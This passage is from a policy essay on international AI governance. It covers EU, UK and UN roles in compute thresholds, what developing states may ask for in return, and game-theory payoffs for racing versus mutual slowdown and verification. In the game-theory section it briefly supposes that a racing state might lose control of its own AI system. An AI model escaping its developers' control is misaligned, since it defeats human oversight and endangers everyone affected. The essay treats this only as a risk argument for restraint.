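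### The European Union, the United Kingdom and the UN

Unlike the others, the EU already has a single threshold that binds 27 countries and a procedure for changing it. But it can offer little restraint by its own companies, because American and Chinese companies make most of the models above that threshold. EU officials have also spent much of 2026 seeking access to American models, which gives the US government some leverage over what the EU asks for.

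Britain has no compute threshold in law and has focused on testing models. It hosted the first AI summit in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, governments said they would identify thresholds at which the risks from frontier AI would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit in Paris. Belfield expected these summits to produce the standards for his proposed agency. The Paris summit in February 2025 produced no shared thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its closing declaration. Joint testing between national institutes has made more progress than the summits.

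The UN includes nearly every state but has no power to set a threshold. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue on AI governance, neither of which can bind governments. The Security Council could impose sanctions, but the United States and China can both veto them. A UN agency could therefore inspect the two countries that matter most only for as long as they consent.

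### What other states want in return

A cap on AI training would have little effect today on a country with no frontier developer, but it could lock in that country's dependence on others. These countries have good reason to ask for chips, models and training in return. The IAEA's founding statute set a precedent by making the agency responsible for spreading the benefits of atomic energy as well as guarding against military use. Before the Paris summit, its head, Anne Bouverot, called for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI, a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries, and a World AI Organization with binding standards.

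However, sharing chips generously can undermine the limits. Even 1% of the world's AI chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about two weeks. Similarly, India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

Remote access is safer for the supplier, but the customer can lose it overnight, as Anthropic's foreign users did in June. The IAEA keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries that lose their normal supply for political reasons. An AI agency could similarly keep a reserve of computing time for member states that follow the rules, regardless of their relations with the United States or China.

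A country might also profit by staying out and hosting developers who want to avoid the rules, as long as it can get chips. If China exports large numbers of its own chips and stays outside the agreement, countries could choose between two suppliers with different rules, and the threat of exclusion would be much weaker.

### Would slowing alone be a mistake?

The usual argument against restraint is that a rival will use the time to get ahead. Suppose each of two countries values the outcomes like this:

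| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We slow** | 3 | 0 |
| **We race** | 4 | 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, a government scores one point more by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by both slowing down. A government that believes these numbers shouldn't slow down alone.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is nonetheless the rational choice for each state. One way to reach that conclusion is to suppose that the winner might lose control of its own system, which could make racing alone worth 2 instead of 4. Slowing is then the best response to a rival that slows. With these numbers, a country should slow if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to slow too.

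Verification can help even if the race is winnable. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*, early enough for the other side to start racing again, which leaves both with 1. Cheating is then worth

4 × (1 − d) + 1 × d = 4 − 3d,

which is less than the 3 points for honest restraint if *d* is above one-third. But if a government thinks that winning would bring lasting dominance, worth 21 points instead of 4, the required chance of detection rises to 90%. Much of the disagreement about whether verification is good enough therefore comes from different beliefs about the prize. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds, even on pessimistic assumptions, that many agreements could be verifiable without speculative technology, though some would need major investment. Detection also has to come in time. Finding a secret training run after the model is finished would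 not restore the balance.

The argument for the United States slowing down alone is that if Chinese developers rely heavily on distilling American models and reusing published methods, they would soon have less to copy. Judging by the lag of the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, the United States could pause for about half a year before losing its lead in cyber capabilities. After that, Chinese companies would have to find the next advances themselves, with far less compute than their American competitors.

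Nobody knows how much of China's progress depends on copying, so that dependence is a risky basis for a long pause. It better supports a short pause, or keeping the strongest models from general release while research continues, which would slow copying without slowing the leader. Bessent takes the opposite view and calls America's lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress towards global governance may only become politically feasible in a crisis. A crisis would leave little time to draft rules or register chips, so what governments could agree on would depend largely on work done beforehand. It could also set the two powers against each other if one suspected the other's model of causing the damage. Their main arrangement for that situation is the incident channel, which is untested.
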